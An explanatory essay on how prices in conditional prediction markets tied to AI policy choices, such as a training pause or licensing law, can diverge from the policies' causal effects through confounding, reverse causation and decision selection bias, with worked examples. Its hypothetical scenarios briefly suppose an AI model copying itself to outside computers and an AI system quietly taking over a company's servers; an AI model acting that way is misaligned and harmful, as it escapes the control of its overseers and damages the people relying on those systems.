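# Selection and confounding in prediction market prices conditional on AI policy choices

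## How conditional markets work and what their prices mean

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event. A contract might pay $1 if a certain party wins an election and nothing if it loses. If it trades at 70 cents, people usually take this to mean that traders collectively give the party about a 70% chance. In a conditional market, the organiser refunds every bet unless a stated condition is met. The condition can be a choice, such as a new law, a pause in AI development or a laboratory's decision to release a model. The price is then a forecast for the case where somebody makes that choice.

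A legislator can use a forecast that an AI disaster has a 13% chance to judge how worried to be, but not to decide what to do. The economist Robin Hanson, who has promoted conditional markets since the 1990s, told the charity evaluator GiveWell that most prediction markets have produced unconditional forecasts, which do not directly estimate the results of possible courses of action (*A conversation with Robin Hanson on January 15, 2014*, 2014). Two conditional markets, one for the case where a law passes and one for the case where it fails, seem to let legislators compare those results, but whether they do depends on what their prices mean.

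### One contract, three endings

Suppose a law would require a government licence to train the largest AI models. Let A be the event that the law passes by the end of 2027. Let Y be the event that, between then and the end of 2030, an AI system causes a disaster with at least 100 deaths. A conditional contract on Y given A sells for 20 cents.

If the law passes and the disaster happens, the buyer collects $1, a gain of 80 cents. If the law passes and there is no disaster, she loses her 20 cents to the seller. If the law does not pass, the organiser cancels the trade at the end of 2027 and refunds both sides, whether or not the disaster happens.

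The same contract can be written as a simple bet. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the blogger dynomight describes one on a climate treaty. One person stakes $9 that emissions will rise, another stakes $1 that they will fall, and both get their money back if the treaty never becomes law. These stakes are equivalent to a price of 90 cents.

Suppose a trader is deciding how much to pay for the licensing contract. She is risk-neutral, meaning she cares only about her average gain, and she holds the following beliefs.

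| Ending | Her probability | Her gain at price p |
|---|---|---|
| Law passes, disaster | 6% | 1 − p |
| Law passes, no disaster | 24% | −p |
| Law does not pass | 70% | 0 |

Her expected gain is 0.06(1 − p) − 0.24p, or 0.06 − 0.30p. It is zero at p = 0.20. Below 20 cents she wants to buy and above it she wants to sell. In general the expected gain from buying is

P(A) × [P(Y | A) − p],

where P(Y | A) is the conditional probability, the chance of Y in the worlds where A happens. So P(Y | A) is the price at which she has no reason to trade, and a market full of people who share her beliefs should settle there.

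The chance that the law passes does not affect the fair price, but a trader's expected profit is proportional to it. At a mistaken price of 15 cents, our trader expects to make 1.5 cents per contract. If the law had only a 2% chance of passing, she would expect to make a tenth of a cent from the same trade, and she might not bother.

### The same price from other contracts

*Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson 2007) describes how a trader can get the same conditional bet without any cancelled trades. A bank can safely exchange $1 for a pair of assets, "pays $1 if the law passes" and "pays $1 if it does not", because exactly one of them will pay. A trader who wants to bet only on what happens if the law passes stakes the first asset and keeps the second. If the law fails, the second asset pays back her $1.

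What she buys with the first asset is some amount of "pays $1 if the law passes and there is a disaster". The rate of exchange between the two assets is the conditional probability:

P(Y | A) = P(A and Y) / P(A).

With the numbers above, an ordinary market on "law and disaster" would trade at 6 cents and one on "law" at 30 cents, so P(Y | A) is 6/30, or 20%. Calculating P(Y | not A) takes a third market, on disaster with or without the law. If it trades at 13 cents, the chance that there is a disaster and no law is 13% minus 6%, or 7%. The chance of no law is 70%, so P(Y | not A) is 7/70, or 10%.

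In February 1996, the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange at the University of Iowa, opened a conditional market on how the two main parties would split the presidential vote given each possible Republican nominee. Berg and Rietz (2003) explain in *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems* that contracts tied to a candidate who lost the nomination became worthless, with no refund. The Republican and Democratic contracts for each candidate together paid exactly $1 if he won the nomination, so the sum of their prices estimated his chance of winning it. Dividing the Republican contract's price by that sum gives the conditional forecast, which is his expected share of the two-party vote if nominated. For example, if the pair cost 60 cents and the Republican contract cost 27 cents (invented prices), traders expected him to take 45% of that vote if nominated.

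All of this assumes that a dollar is worth the same to traders however things turn out, as Hanson acknowledges in a footnote. The assumption is shaky for AI disasters, because winnings that arrive only after a catastrophe may not buy much, and traders who think so will pay less than P(Y | A). Money also sits idle for years while a bet waits to settle. Hanson proposes letting people bet with index fund shares or inflation-indexed bonds, which earn a return in the meantime.

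### Conditional and interventional probability

In the licensing example, disasters are twice as likely in worlds with the law (20%) as in worlds without it (10%). This difference is not enough to conclude that the law causes disasters, as an everyday case shows.

Suppose a commuter takes an umbrella to the bus stop on 18 of 20 rainy mornings and 2 of 80 dry ones. Her bus runs late on half of rainy mornings and a tenth of dry ones, and her umbrella has no effect on it. On the 20 umbrella mornings, the bus is late 9.2 times on average (half of 18 plus a tenth of 2), or 46% of the time. On the other 80, it is late 8.8 times, or 11%. The correct prices for conditional markets on a late bus are therefore 46 cents given an umbrella and 11 cents given no umbrella.

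Now suppose her flatmate tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to pack the umbrella or hide it. It rains on a fifth of the mornings with the umbrella and a fifth of those without, so the bus is late 18% of the time in both cases. That 18% is the interventional probability, P(Y | do(A)), which is the chance of Y if an outside intervention brought about A, regardless of what would otherwise have led to A. The causal effect of a choice is the difference between the interventional probabilities under that choice and under the alternative. Here the umbrella's effect on whether the bus is late is 18% minus 18%, or zero.

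Rain is a confounder, something that affects both which choice people make and how things turn out. If c stands for the weather, and the weather is the only confounder, the two kinds of probability are

P(Y | A) = Σ P(Y | A, c) × P(c | A)

P(Y | do(A)) = Σ P(Y | A, c) × P(c).

The formulas differ only in their weights. The conditional probability weights each kind of weather by how common it is on umbrella mornings, and the interventional probability weights it by how common it is on all mornings. If the commuter decided whether to take an umbrella without regard to the weather, the weights would match and the two probabilities would be equal.

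A trader in the umbrella market can ignore the flatmate's coin, because her bet stands only on mornings when the commuter takes the umbrella for the commuter's own reasons. She therefore makes money by trading on the 46% figure. The same is true of the licensing market. Legislators might pass the law mainly if AI systems have already begun to cause trouble, and a trader who bids 20 cents is right to take that into account.

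### Scoring rules and market scoring rules

Much of the theory of when traders report honestly leaves buyers and sellers out and starts from a scoring rule, a formula that pays a forecaster according to her forecast and what then happens. A common one is the quadratic rule, which Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, traces to a 1950 paper by Brier. For an event that either happens or does not, a forecaster who reports probability r receives

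2r − [r² + (1 − r)²] if the event happens, and

2(1 − r) − [r² + (1 − r)²] if it does not.

Say the units are dollars and the forecaster believes the event has a 70% chance of happening. If she reports 70%, she gets 82 cents if it happens and 2 cents if it doesn't, so her expected payoff is 58 cents. If she exaggerates and reports 90%, she gets 98 cents or loses 62, and her expected payoff drops to 50 cents. If she reports 50%, she gets 50 cents either way. Misreporting always lowers her expected payoff by twice the square of the difference between her report and her belief (2 × 0.2², or 8 cents, in both examples).

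A payment rule is strictly proper if only the honest forecast maximizes expected pay. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) points out that a flat fee of $5 gives a forecaster no reason to lie, but no reason to be accurate either. Some simple formulas even reward dishonest reports. Suppose a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance reports a probability r, and is paid r dollars if the event happens and 1 − r dollars if it does not. The forecaster would do best to report 100%, which yields an expected 70 cents, compared with 58 cents for reporting honestly.

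A scoring rule works for one forecaster, but with many, the organiser gets different forecasts and has no obvious way to merge them. Hanson's market scoring rule solves this by keeping one public forecast that anybody may change at any time. Whoever changes it receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced.

Suppose the forecast opens at 50% and a trader moves it to 70%. She gains 32 cents if the event happens (a score of 82 minus the opening 50) and loses 48 if it does not (2 minus 50). If she believes the probability is 70%, she expects to gain 8 cents on average. A second trader who then moves the forecast to 90% will gain 16 cents or lose 64. Each is in effect betting that the event will happen, at odds that worsen the further they push the forecast. Each trader also pays off the one before, so the organiser owes only the difference between the last score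 and the opening one, which here is at most 50 cents however many people trade. The method also works with a single trader, which matters for obscure policy questions where a buyer might wait a long time for a seller.

The previous forecast is fixed by the time a trader arrives, so she maximizes her pay from the present trade by reporting what she believes. But Chen and colleagues note that a trader who plans to come back might post a false forecast, let others follow it, and profit from correcting them. Honest reporting is therefore guaranteed only for myopic traders, who ignore how the present trade affects later ones. To make the market conditional, the organiser runs a separate market of this kind for each option and voids the payments for every option not taken.

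### Markets that advise and markets that decide

In *Policy Markets*, a web page dated 25 April 1996, Hanson proposed using called-off bets to guide policy. In his example, one bet on war would stand only if Bill Clinton won re-election, and another only if he lost. Hanson's retrospective *My Best Idea* (2026) describes the proposal as combining two older ideas, that speculative markets are good at pooling information and that information is valuable mainly when it informs a particular decision. Conditional contracts already existed, since the Iowa contracts had begun trading less than three months before his page appeared, but Hanson added the plan to build markets around decisions. He set out this plan in a 1999 article, "Decision Markets", and soon afterwards named the use of such markets in government "futarchy".

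Under futarchy, as Hanson describes it, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and traders bet on what that measure will be with and without each proposed policy. If the price is clearly higher with the policy than without it, the policy becomes law. He also sketches a version for companies, in which two markets trade the company's stock, one on condition that the board dismisses the chief executive and one on condition that it keeps him. The board must dismiss him if bids in the dismissal market stay above asking prices in the other market for 90% of the last week of a quarter.

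In the strict sense, a decision market combines a set of conditional markets, one for each option, with a decision rule that turns their forecasts into a choice (*Securities Based Decision Markets*, 2021). An advisory market has no such rule, so the decision maker may follow the prices, weigh them against other evidence or ignore them. Hanson uses "decision market" for both kinds, but the difference affects which errors to expect.

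### Two separate failures

An accurate conditional price may not estimate a causal effect, as in the umbrella market. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* constructs another example, in which the winner of a US presidential election has no influence on whether the country suffers a nuclear attack, yet the chance of attack is 1/3 given one winner and 1/4 given the other. A voter who used those prices to choose a president would be acting on a difference in risk that the choice does not cause. In *Decision Markets*, slides for an October 1999 talk, Hanson (1999) warned of a version of this problem that arises when the person deciding knows more than the traders. In *Conditional Markets*, a later set of slides, he judged such cases uncommon.

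Traders in a decision market may also have reason not to give accurate conditional prices. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager who will hire whichever of two developers the market gives the higher chance of finishing a project on time. The prices stand at 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. A trader believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If she only raises A to 70%, the manager hires B, the organiser voids the market on A, and she earns nothing. If she also drives B's price below 70%, the manager hires A and she is paid for improving the forecast for A. She loses nothing on her false price for B, because B isn't hired and nobody finds out how B would have done.

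In the hiring example, the price for B is wrong even though there is no confounder. In the umbrella market, the commuter ignores the prices, so nobody profits by distorting them, but the 46-cent price is still useless as a guide to how umbrellas affect buses. Most policy markets will fall between these two cases. If a government promised to follow the prices mechanically, officials' private knowledge would have less room to influence the choice, but traders would have a much stronger reason to manipulate the prices.

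## Why a price conditional on an AI policy differs from the policy's effect

A government that reads prices in a market on AI policy as the effects of its options can make the wrong choice, even if the prices are exactly right, every trader is honest, and nobody has a reason to manipulate the market. In the invented example below, a pause in AI development cuts the risk of a catastrophe by more than a third, yet accurate market prices imply that the risk is twice as high with a pause as without one.

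### A pause after a warning sign

A government will decide in 2028 whether to pause the training of the largest AI models. Two markets are already open, one conditional on a pause and one on no pause. In both, traders bet on whether AI will cause a catastrophe between the decision and the end of 2035.

Before the decision, a severe warning sign may appear, such as testers discovering that a new model has copied itself to outside computers. The chance of such a sign is 20%. The government has a 50% chance of pausing if the sign appears and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The sign also means AI systems are more dangerous than people had thought. If it appears, the risk of catastrophe is 30% without a pause and 20% with one. If it doesn't, the risk is 4% without a pause and 2% with one. Traders know all these figures, but they must trade before they know whether the sign will appear.

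| World | Chance of this world | Risk of catastrophe in it | Chance of this world and a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, pause | 10% | 20% | 2.00% |
| Sign, no pause | 10% | 30% | 3.00% |
| No sign, pause | 4% | 2% | 0.08% |
| No sign, no pause | 76% | 4% | 3.04% |

The government pauses in 14% of worlds. A catastrophe happens with a pause in 2.08% of worlds and without one in 6.04%. The correct price of a catastrophe is therefore 2.08/14, or 14.9%, given a pause and 6.04/86, or 7.0%, given no pause.

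Now suppose some outside power imposed the pause, or forbade it, without looking at any evidence. The sign would then appear in 20% of worlds either way, and the interventional probabilities would be

P(catastrophe | do(pause)) = 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%

P(catastrophe | do(no pause)) = 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 4% = 9.2%.

So the pause lowers the risk by 3.6 points, but the price conditional on a pause is 7.8 points higher than the price conditional on no pause. Both calculations use the same four risk figures. The prices are misleading because the sign appears in 71% of the worlds with a pause (10 of 14) and only 12% of the worlds without one (10 of 86). A pause reduces risk whether or not there is a sign, but it looks harmful when the two cases are combined. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

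As in the umbrella market, nobody can make money by correcting these prices. A trader who sells the pause contract at 10 cents loses an average of 4.9 cents when the contract stands.

To see where the 7.8 points come from, take the worlds where the government pauses and ask what the risk would have been if it hadn't. The sign appears in 71.4% of those worlds, so the answer is 0.714 × 30% + 0.286 × 4%, or 22.6%. The apparent difference then splits into two parts (calculated from unrounded figures):

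14.9% − 7.0% = (14.9% − 22.6%) + (22.6% − 7.0%)

+7.8 points = −7.7 points + 15.5 points.

The −7.7 is the real effect of the pause in the worlds where it happens. It is larger than the average effect of −3.6 because the government mostly pauses when the sign has appeared, and that is when a pause does most good. The +15.5 is the selection term, which measures how much more dangerous those worlds were to begin with. It is the product of two numbers:

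(30% − 4%) × (71.4% − 11.6%) = 15.5 points.

The first is how much the sign raises the risk when there is no pause, and the second is how much more common the sign is in worlds with a pause. Neither includes the benefit of pausing, so if a pause did nothing, the market would still show it as 15.5 points worse than carrying on.

*Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026), a study of AI models that forecast time series, proves a general version of this result. Even the best possible forecaster trained on observed data gives the interventional difference plus a confounding term. The term is zero if the forecaster's information blocks every "back-door path", a route by which something that influences the choice also influences the outcome. Here the sign creates the only such path. If it had already appeared when people traded, the prices would be 20% given a pause and 30% given none,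 and both would be correct.

Prices can mislead even if the government does not react very sharply to the sign. Suppose the chance of a pause is 30% after a sign and 10% otherwise, which leaves the overall chance at 14%. The prices become 9.7% given a pause and 8.2% given no pause, so the pause still looks harmful. If the chance of a pause after a sign is 50%, as in the table, the prices rank the two options correctly only when the chance without a sign is above 26%.

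### Common causes

The 30% and 10% come from a two-day workshop on AI policy held in 2023 by the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had called for a six-month pause in AI development. Participants put the chance that the United States would restrict computing power for AI training by 2025 at 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first, and at 10% if not. They reasoned that such a catastrophe could win support for policies that were then politically infeasible. Only five or six people answered a typical question, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. A pair of questions on the Metaculus site produced the same threefold ratio. There, 28 forecasters gave a 3% chance of a halt to training over a dangerous capability if a language model passed a test of autonomous replication, and 1% if none did.

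If an incident prompts a policy and also shows that AI is dangerous, it is a common cause of the policy and the later harm, which makes protective policies look worse than they are. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* gives an extreme example. The company asked the AI model Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an AI-caused event with more than $1 billion in damages. The model's estimate was 62% if the United States legislated a pause on frontier training before the end of 2026 and 8% if it did not. It estimated only a 1.5% chance of such a law, and its explanation was that only something drastic could bring the law about within weeks, so a world with the law is "overwhelmingly a world reached through a shock."

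FutureSearch considers this a well-reasoned conditional forecast and blames the question. Even if the model's numbers are correct, the 62% is of little use to a legislator. In the 98.5% of worlds without the law, the risk is 8%. If somebody ruled the law out, only the other 1.5% of worlds could change, so the overall risk would be between 7.9% and 9.4%. If somebody imposed the law, the 98.5% would all change, and the forecast gives no information about how, so the overall risk could be anywhere from 0.9% to 99.4%. Whenever one option is very unlikely, its conditional price can be this far from its interventional probability, while the price for the likely option stays close to its own.

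Common causes can also make a policy look safer than it is. Suppose a legislature would repeal its safety-testing rules only after several years without a serious AI incident. Those years are evidence that AI systems are fairly safe, so the price of a disaster conditional on repeal is low, even if repeal makes disasters somewhat more likely.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, an essay from January 2026, makes the same point with a proposal for a giant half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square. The statue is a waste of money, but people approve such things when the economy is strong, so national welfare is high in the worlds where they approve it. Conversely, a stimulus package may help, but its approval suggests that a crisis is coming, so the conditional price makes it look harmful.

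In the essay's model, times are either good or bad, and a policy is more likely in one than in the other. Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, welfare is 0.5 higher in good times, and the statue has a 70% chance of being built in good times and a 30% chance in bad. (The two percentages are invented.) The selection term is then 0.5 × (70% − 30%), or 0.2, so a statue that lowers welfare by 0.1 seems to raise it by 0.1. In this model, the distortion is largest when people are most unsure which kind of times lie ahead, which is also when they would most want to consult a market.

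### Reverse causation

Sometimes the outcome itself brings about the policy. dynomight imagines a climate treaty that does nothing, but that voters demand because rising emissions frighten them. Since the treaty is more likely to pass when emissions rise, traders correctly bet on higher emissions if it becomes law.

A badly worded AI contract could easily make a law with no effect look harmful by counting disasters that happened before the law passed. Suppose the contract covers any AI disaster between now and 2030, given that a licensing law passes by 2028. There is a 10% chance of a disaster before the vote and, for simplicity, no chance of one afterwards. The law has no effect on anything, but its chance of passing is 60% if the disaster has happened and 10% if it hasn't. The law and the disaster both happen in 6% of worlds, and the law passes without a disaster in 9%, so the price of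 a disaster given the law is 6/15, or 40%. The price given no law is 4/85, or 4.7%.

A conditional price makes a policy look better than it is when good results lead to the policy. If AI tools had already sped up drug development, regulators might loosen the rules on using them. The market price of faster drug development given looser rules would then reflect the earlier successes as well as any effect of the new rules.

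An organiser can rule out reverse causation by counting only events after the decision, as the pause contract does. This does not remove common causes. It also fails when the outcome is already developing when the decision is made. If an AI system has quietly taken over a company's servers before a vote, and some legislators suspect it, the damage a year later is still part of the reason they voted for the law.

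### What a choice reveals about the chooser

A choice can also change what traders believe about the people making it. dynomight discusses a 2022 market on whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, given that NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. The price might be high because NATO and Russian planes could clash. But a declaration would also suggest that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and aggressive leaders might do other dangerous things, such as sending tanks. The price would include the risk from those actions even if the no-fly zone itself were harmless.

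With AI policy, this kind of bias will often make a policy look better than it is. A government that manages to pass a well-designed safety rule is probably competent in other ways too, and may have good inspectors and a working emergency plan. Suppose the next government has a 30% chance of being competent. A competent government has a 60% chance of passing the rule and a 4% risk of an AI disaster, while an incompetent one has a 10% chance of passing it and a 12% risk of a disaster. Suppose also that the rule itself has no effect on the risk.

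The next government is competent in 72% of the worlds where the rule passes and in 16% of the worlds where it doesn't. The prices are therefore 6.2% given the rule and 10.7% given no rule. A lobby group could truthfully report that market prices imply a 42% lower risk with the rule. If an incompetent government then copied the rule, its risk would still be 12%.

Confounding could explain part of the gap between two forecasts from the Metaculus workshop. Participants put the chance that AI agents would improve themselves recursively at 90% if nobody restricted the interfaces through which programs call AI models, and at 67% if somebody did. The workshop's report concluded that raising the chance of restrictions could have a large impact for anyone worried about self-improvement. That may be right, since the restrictions are meant to stop programs from making those calls. But participants gave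 the restrictions only a 7% chance by 2027, and a government willing to impose them would probably have taken other precautions too. The two percentages don't show how much of the 23-point gap comes from the restrictions themselves.

A policy choice can also suggest something bad about whoever makes it. If a government nationalised its country's AI laboratories, traders might conclude that it was preparing for a conflict, and the price of a catastrophe conditional on nationalisation would include the risk of war.

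### Choosers who know more than traders

Suppose a laboratory is deciding whether to release a model and has run tests that traders haven't seen. Given what traders know, there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model has a 10% chance of leading to a disaster, and releasing a safe one has a 1% chance. The laboratory knows from the tests which kind it has. It releases 90% of safe models and, perhaps under commercial pressure, 10% of dangerous ones.

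Only 2.7% of the models the laboratory releases are dangerous, so the correct price of a disaster given release is 1.2%. If a government ordered the release whatever the tests showed, the risk would be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1%, or 2.8%. The price understates the risk of an ordered release because it reflects the laboratory's caution in choosing what to release. A regulator who treated 1.2% as the model's own risk, and waived the tests as unnecessary, would more than double the risk.

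When a laboratory holds back, its private information can make that choice look worse than it is. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate history* is a 2026 April Fools' story in which the AI company Anthropic halts its training runs and gives almost no reason. One commenter objected that the real company would pause only "because something scared them". If so, a trader who hears of a pause should raise her estimate of the danger, and the price of a catastrophe given a voluntary pause will be high even if pausing helps. With donations, the bias more often makes the choice look better than it is. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* points out that a donor's gift is evidence that a project will succeed, because he would not have paid for one he expected to fail.

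The bias shrinks as forecasters learn more of what the decision-maker knows. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes giving AI forecasters read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading laboratory. They would estimate, for example, the chance of a biological disaster given that a laboratory deploys its next model without extra safeguards, and a high estimate would trigger regulation. Since the forecasters would see most of what the laboratory sees, they would learn little from its decision to deploy. Abaluck accepts that forecasts of each regulation's effects are in principle more useful for decisions. He argues that a conditional forecast can at least show that some action is needed, though not which one.

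His rule for ending a pause is more vulnerable. Under it, work would resume once the forecast risk given resumption had stayed low, say below 1%, for a fixed period. Resumption would then be evidence that the risk had fallen below 1%, so a forecaster who took the question literally could answer "below 1%" on the first day of the pause, however dangerous the model was that day. To avoid this, the question would have to specify that work resumes today.

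Dynomight describes a similar problem with a proposal to let people bet on whether the blogger Scott Alexander would reinstate a banned commenter, given that he read the commenter's appeal. If an assistant forwards only appeals with at least an 80% chance of success, the price should be at least 80% for every appeal, including the hopeless ones. A reader of the essay pointed out that this may not hold if some traders can judge appeals better than the assistant, because they would sell at 80% the ones they expected to fail.

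### Hanson's chief executive

Hanson uses the term "decision selection bias" for the error that arises when decision makers know more than traders. His standard illustration is a figure about a board deciding whether to dismiss the company's chief executive. One axis shows the value of the company's stock if the board dismisses him, and the other shows its value if the board keeps him. Traders know only that the true pair of values lies somewhere inside an oval, with every point equally likely. The centre of the oval is on the side where dismissal is better, so based on what traders know, the board should dismiss him.

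The board, however, knows the exact point and picks the better option there. The correct price given dismissal is therefore the average stock value over the points where the board dismisses him, and the correct price given that he stays is the average over the rest. In the figure, the second average is higher, which makes keeping him look better.

Suppose a company's stock will be worth $105 if the board dismisses the CEO. If the board keeps him, the stock will be worth $120 if he is good and $80 if he is not. Each is equally likely, and the board knows which is true. Keeping him yields $100 on average, so traders would recommend dismissal without knowing whether he is good. But the board keeps him only when he is good, so the correct prices are $120 if he stays and $105 if he goes, which makes keeping him look better.

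In *Decision Selection Bias*, a later blog post, Hanson replies that he built the figure as a worst case, with a board that knows everything and an oval shaped to make the problem as bad as possible. He also shows a range of other ovals and concludes that the problem is rare overall. Changing the numbers above shows why he might think so. Suppose the stock could be worth anything from $85 to $125 after a dismissal and, independently, anything from $80 to $120 otherwise. The averages are still $105 and $100, and the board still knows everything, but the prices are now about $110 if he is dismissed and $108 if he stays. Both are too high, but they rank the options correctly. In this example, the ranking flips when hidden information matters much more for one option than for the other.

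This is somewhat reassuring for company boards, but less so for AI policy. The decision whether to release a new AI model is close to Hanson's worst case, because shelving the model has fairly predictable results, while releasing it could go very well or very badly depending on facts that only the laboratory knows.

Hanson's figure also assumes that the board wants what the market predicts, a high stock price, whereas a government cares about more than preventing catastrophes. In the pause example, pausing cuts the risk by 10 points if the sign appears and by 2 points if it does not. A government that cared only about catastrophes would always pause. If it thinks a 5-point cut justifies the economic cost of a pause but a 2-point cut does not, it will pause only after the sign, so the worlds where it pauses will be the dangerous ones. An oval in which the chooser always picks the safer option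 does not cover this case.

### Information that arrives after the trade

A conditional price can differ from a policy's effect even if the chooser knows no more than traders do when they trade. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 essay by the blogger Anders_H, shows this with an example in which Hillary Clinton runs against Jeb Bush and people fear a North Korean attack. There are seven equally likely possible states of the world, and everybody knows what they are.

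| | Clinton wins | Bush wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Jong-un stays in power | 2 states, attack in 1 | 2 states, attack in 1 |
| Rebels overthrow Kim | 1 state, no attack | 2 states, no attack |

An attack follows in one of Clinton's three states and one of Bush's four, so the conditional probabilities are 1/3 and 1/4. But in both of those states the attack would happen whoever was president, so putting either candidate in office by an outside intervention would give a risk of 2/7.

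One reader objected that if people learned Kim's fate before the election, the two prices would be equal, at 1/2 if he survived and zero if he fell. Anders_H replied that the problem arises for people who trade earlier. They expect some event to change the chances of both each decision and the outcome, but they don't yet know how the event will turn out.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson describes the danger as the same sequence, in which people set a price, new information appears, and somebody then makes a decision that depends on it. He thinks organisers can usually avoid this, for instance by announcing the decision time and using only the prices from just before it, or by letting people with inside information trade. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* disputes this, arguing that even when prices alone determine the decision, traders' shared beliefs about what approval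 indicates can be a confounder.

A market on an AI pause falls far short of the conditions Hanson recommends. Nobody can announce years ahead when a legislature will vote, and the people who know most about the danger work for companies that may forbid them to trade. If the market opens five years before the vote, traders have to price in every incident, election and test result that could change legislators' minds.

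## What real markets conditional on AI policy and other decisions show

The pause example uses invented numbers because well-documented trading on outcomes conditional on an AI pause, law or treaty is hard to find. None of the AI forecasts quoted so far came from bets. The workshop and Metaculus collected estimates, and FutureSearch's figures came from a language model. The best evidence about how a market conditional on AI policy would behave comes from older markets on a war and on elections, and from an experiment on thinly traded questions.

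### Policies as outcomes

The workshop's question on computing limits and the Metaculus pair on a halt to training also have danger as the condition and policy as the outcome, which is the reverse of what a legislator needs.

The workshop's figures were a 30% chance of limits after a catastrophe and 10% otherwise. Calculating the chance of a catastrophe given limits also requires the overall chance of a catastrophe. Suppose that is 10% (an invented figure). Limits then follow a catastrophe in 3% of worlds and arrive without one in 9%. A market on whether a moderate catastrophe happens in the period would trade at 3/12, or 25%, given limits, and at 7/88, or 8%, given no limits. This threefold gap comes entirely from catastrophes prompting limits, because the participants' figures include no estimate of whether limits prevent catastrophes.

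AI markets may be scarce partly because few people want to trade on policy. In *Information Markets* (2006), edited by Hahn and Tetlock, the economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz looked at what attracted money on TradeSports, a betting exchange of the time. Sport did well and contracts on economic numbers did respectably, but volume fell rapidly as the subject became more wonkish. A contract on whether there would be a Palestinian state by 2005 had little success.

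To draw any conclusion about an AI policy's effect, a researcher would need at least the two conditional prices, the price of the condition, and the number of traders, all from the same moment. She would also want to see how the prices moved when news arrived. The 2022 market on a no-fly zone shows how little she could learn from the two conditional prices alone.

### The no-fly zone

People traded this market with internet points. When dynomight wrote about it, the price of a nuclear launch in 2022, given a NATO no-fly zone anywhere in Ukraine, was 18%.

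Nobody ran a market for the case without a no-fly zone. dynomight worked out that price from two others, one on a launch and one on a declaration:

P(launch | no zone) = [P(launch) − P(zone) × 18%] / [1 − P(zone)].

For example, if the chance of a zone is 5% and the overall chance of a launch is 6%, the chance of a launch without a zone is 5.1%/0.95, or 5.4%. Those two inputs are invented, but 5.4% is the figure dynomight obtained. A launch was therefore 3.3 times as likely with a zone as without one.

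dynomight thinks a clash between NATO and Russian planes is probably the right explanation. In that case the zone adds up to 12.6 points of risk. But the rival explanation, that a declaration would have revealed aggressive leaders, can produce the same prices with no effect at all. Suppose NATO's leaders have a 10% chance of being aggressive. Aggressive leaders declare a zone 35% of the time and others 2% of the time. The risk of a launch is 25% under aggressive leaders and 4% under others, zone or no zone. The leaders are then aggressive in 66% of the worlds with a zone and 7% of the worlds without one, and the correct prices are 18% and 5.4%.

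The 18% may also include worlds where Russia used a nuclear weapon first and NATO responded with a no-fly zone, because the question's title doesn't require the launch to come after the declaration.

If NATO had declared the zone, traders would have moved the overall chance of a launch to about 18% whether they feared the zone itself or what it revealed about NATO's leaders, so the declaration would not have shown which explanation was right. Public news from some other decision that the leaders were aggressive would have been more informative, because it would have closed the gap between the two prices if traders feared what the zone revealed, but not if they feared the zone itself.

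NATO never declared a no-fly zone, so the 18% forecast was never tested. No country used a nuclear weapon in 2022, which was the likely outcome whether the risk was 5.4%, 1% or 15%.

### Candidates in 1996 and 2004

The Iowa markets used real money and limited each trader's investment to $500. One of their conditions always came true because the party had to nominate somebody. Between 4 February and 13 March 1996, traders exchanged nearly 9,000 contracts on the possible Republican nominees.

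Berg and Rietz found that prices implied, on average, that Bob Dole would lose to Bill Clinton by 5.2 percentage points if nominated. Dole was ahead on only one day, by 0.3 points. The other active candidates had an average forecast lead of 0.9 points, and at least one of them was always forecast to beat Clinton. Dole won the nomination and lost the election by 9.2 points. Berg and Rietz conclude that Republicans could have picked a stronger candidate if they had paid attention to the prices. They also suggest that parties could replace primaries with conditional markets to find the most viable nominee.

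The result supports the forecast for Dole, at least on who would win. It can't support the claim that another nominee would have done better, because the contracts on the other candidates became worthless. Those contracts also applied only in unlikely situations. By early March, Dole had a better than 90% chance of the nomination, yet traders still expected the Republicans to do well if they chose someone outside the list of named candidates. A party that dropped a near-certain nominee at that stage would probably have found someone exceptionally popular, and the price would reflect that.

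Berg and Rietz give other evidence that Dole was a weak candidate. Over 41 days, each one-point rise in his chance of winning the nomination coincided with a rise of about 0.07 points in Clinton's chance of winning the election. But anything else that helped Clinton while Dole was pulling ahead of his rivals would have produced the same pattern.

Their evidence on Colin Powell, a retired general who many people thought would run, is better. On 8 November 1995 Powell announced that he would not run, and Clinton's price jumped by 4.7 standard deviations of its usual daily change. A slow-moving common cause is unlikely to explain a jump on the day of one person's decision. Powell might have stayed out because he knew something that made Clinton look hard to beat, and part of the jump would then reflect that information. If his reasons were personal, the jump is a fair sign that his candidacy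 would have hurt Clinton.

In 2004 Iowa ran a similar market on the Democratic nomination. Wolfers and Zitzewitz give the closing prices for 29 January. The last column of the table adds a test of how fragile each forecast was.

| Nominee | Price of Democratic and Republican contracts | Chance of nomination | Forecast Democratic vote share if nominated | Forecast if the Democratic contract cost one cent less |
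|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Kerry | 34.4¢ and 34.2¢ | 68.6% | 50.1% | 49.4% |
| John Edwards | 8.2¢ and 6.6¢ | 14.8% | 55.4% | 52.2% |
| Howard Dean | 4.0¢ and 4.7¢ | 8.7% | 46.0% | 39.0% |
| Wesley Clark | 2.1¢ and 2.5¢ | 4.6% | 45.7% | 30.6% |

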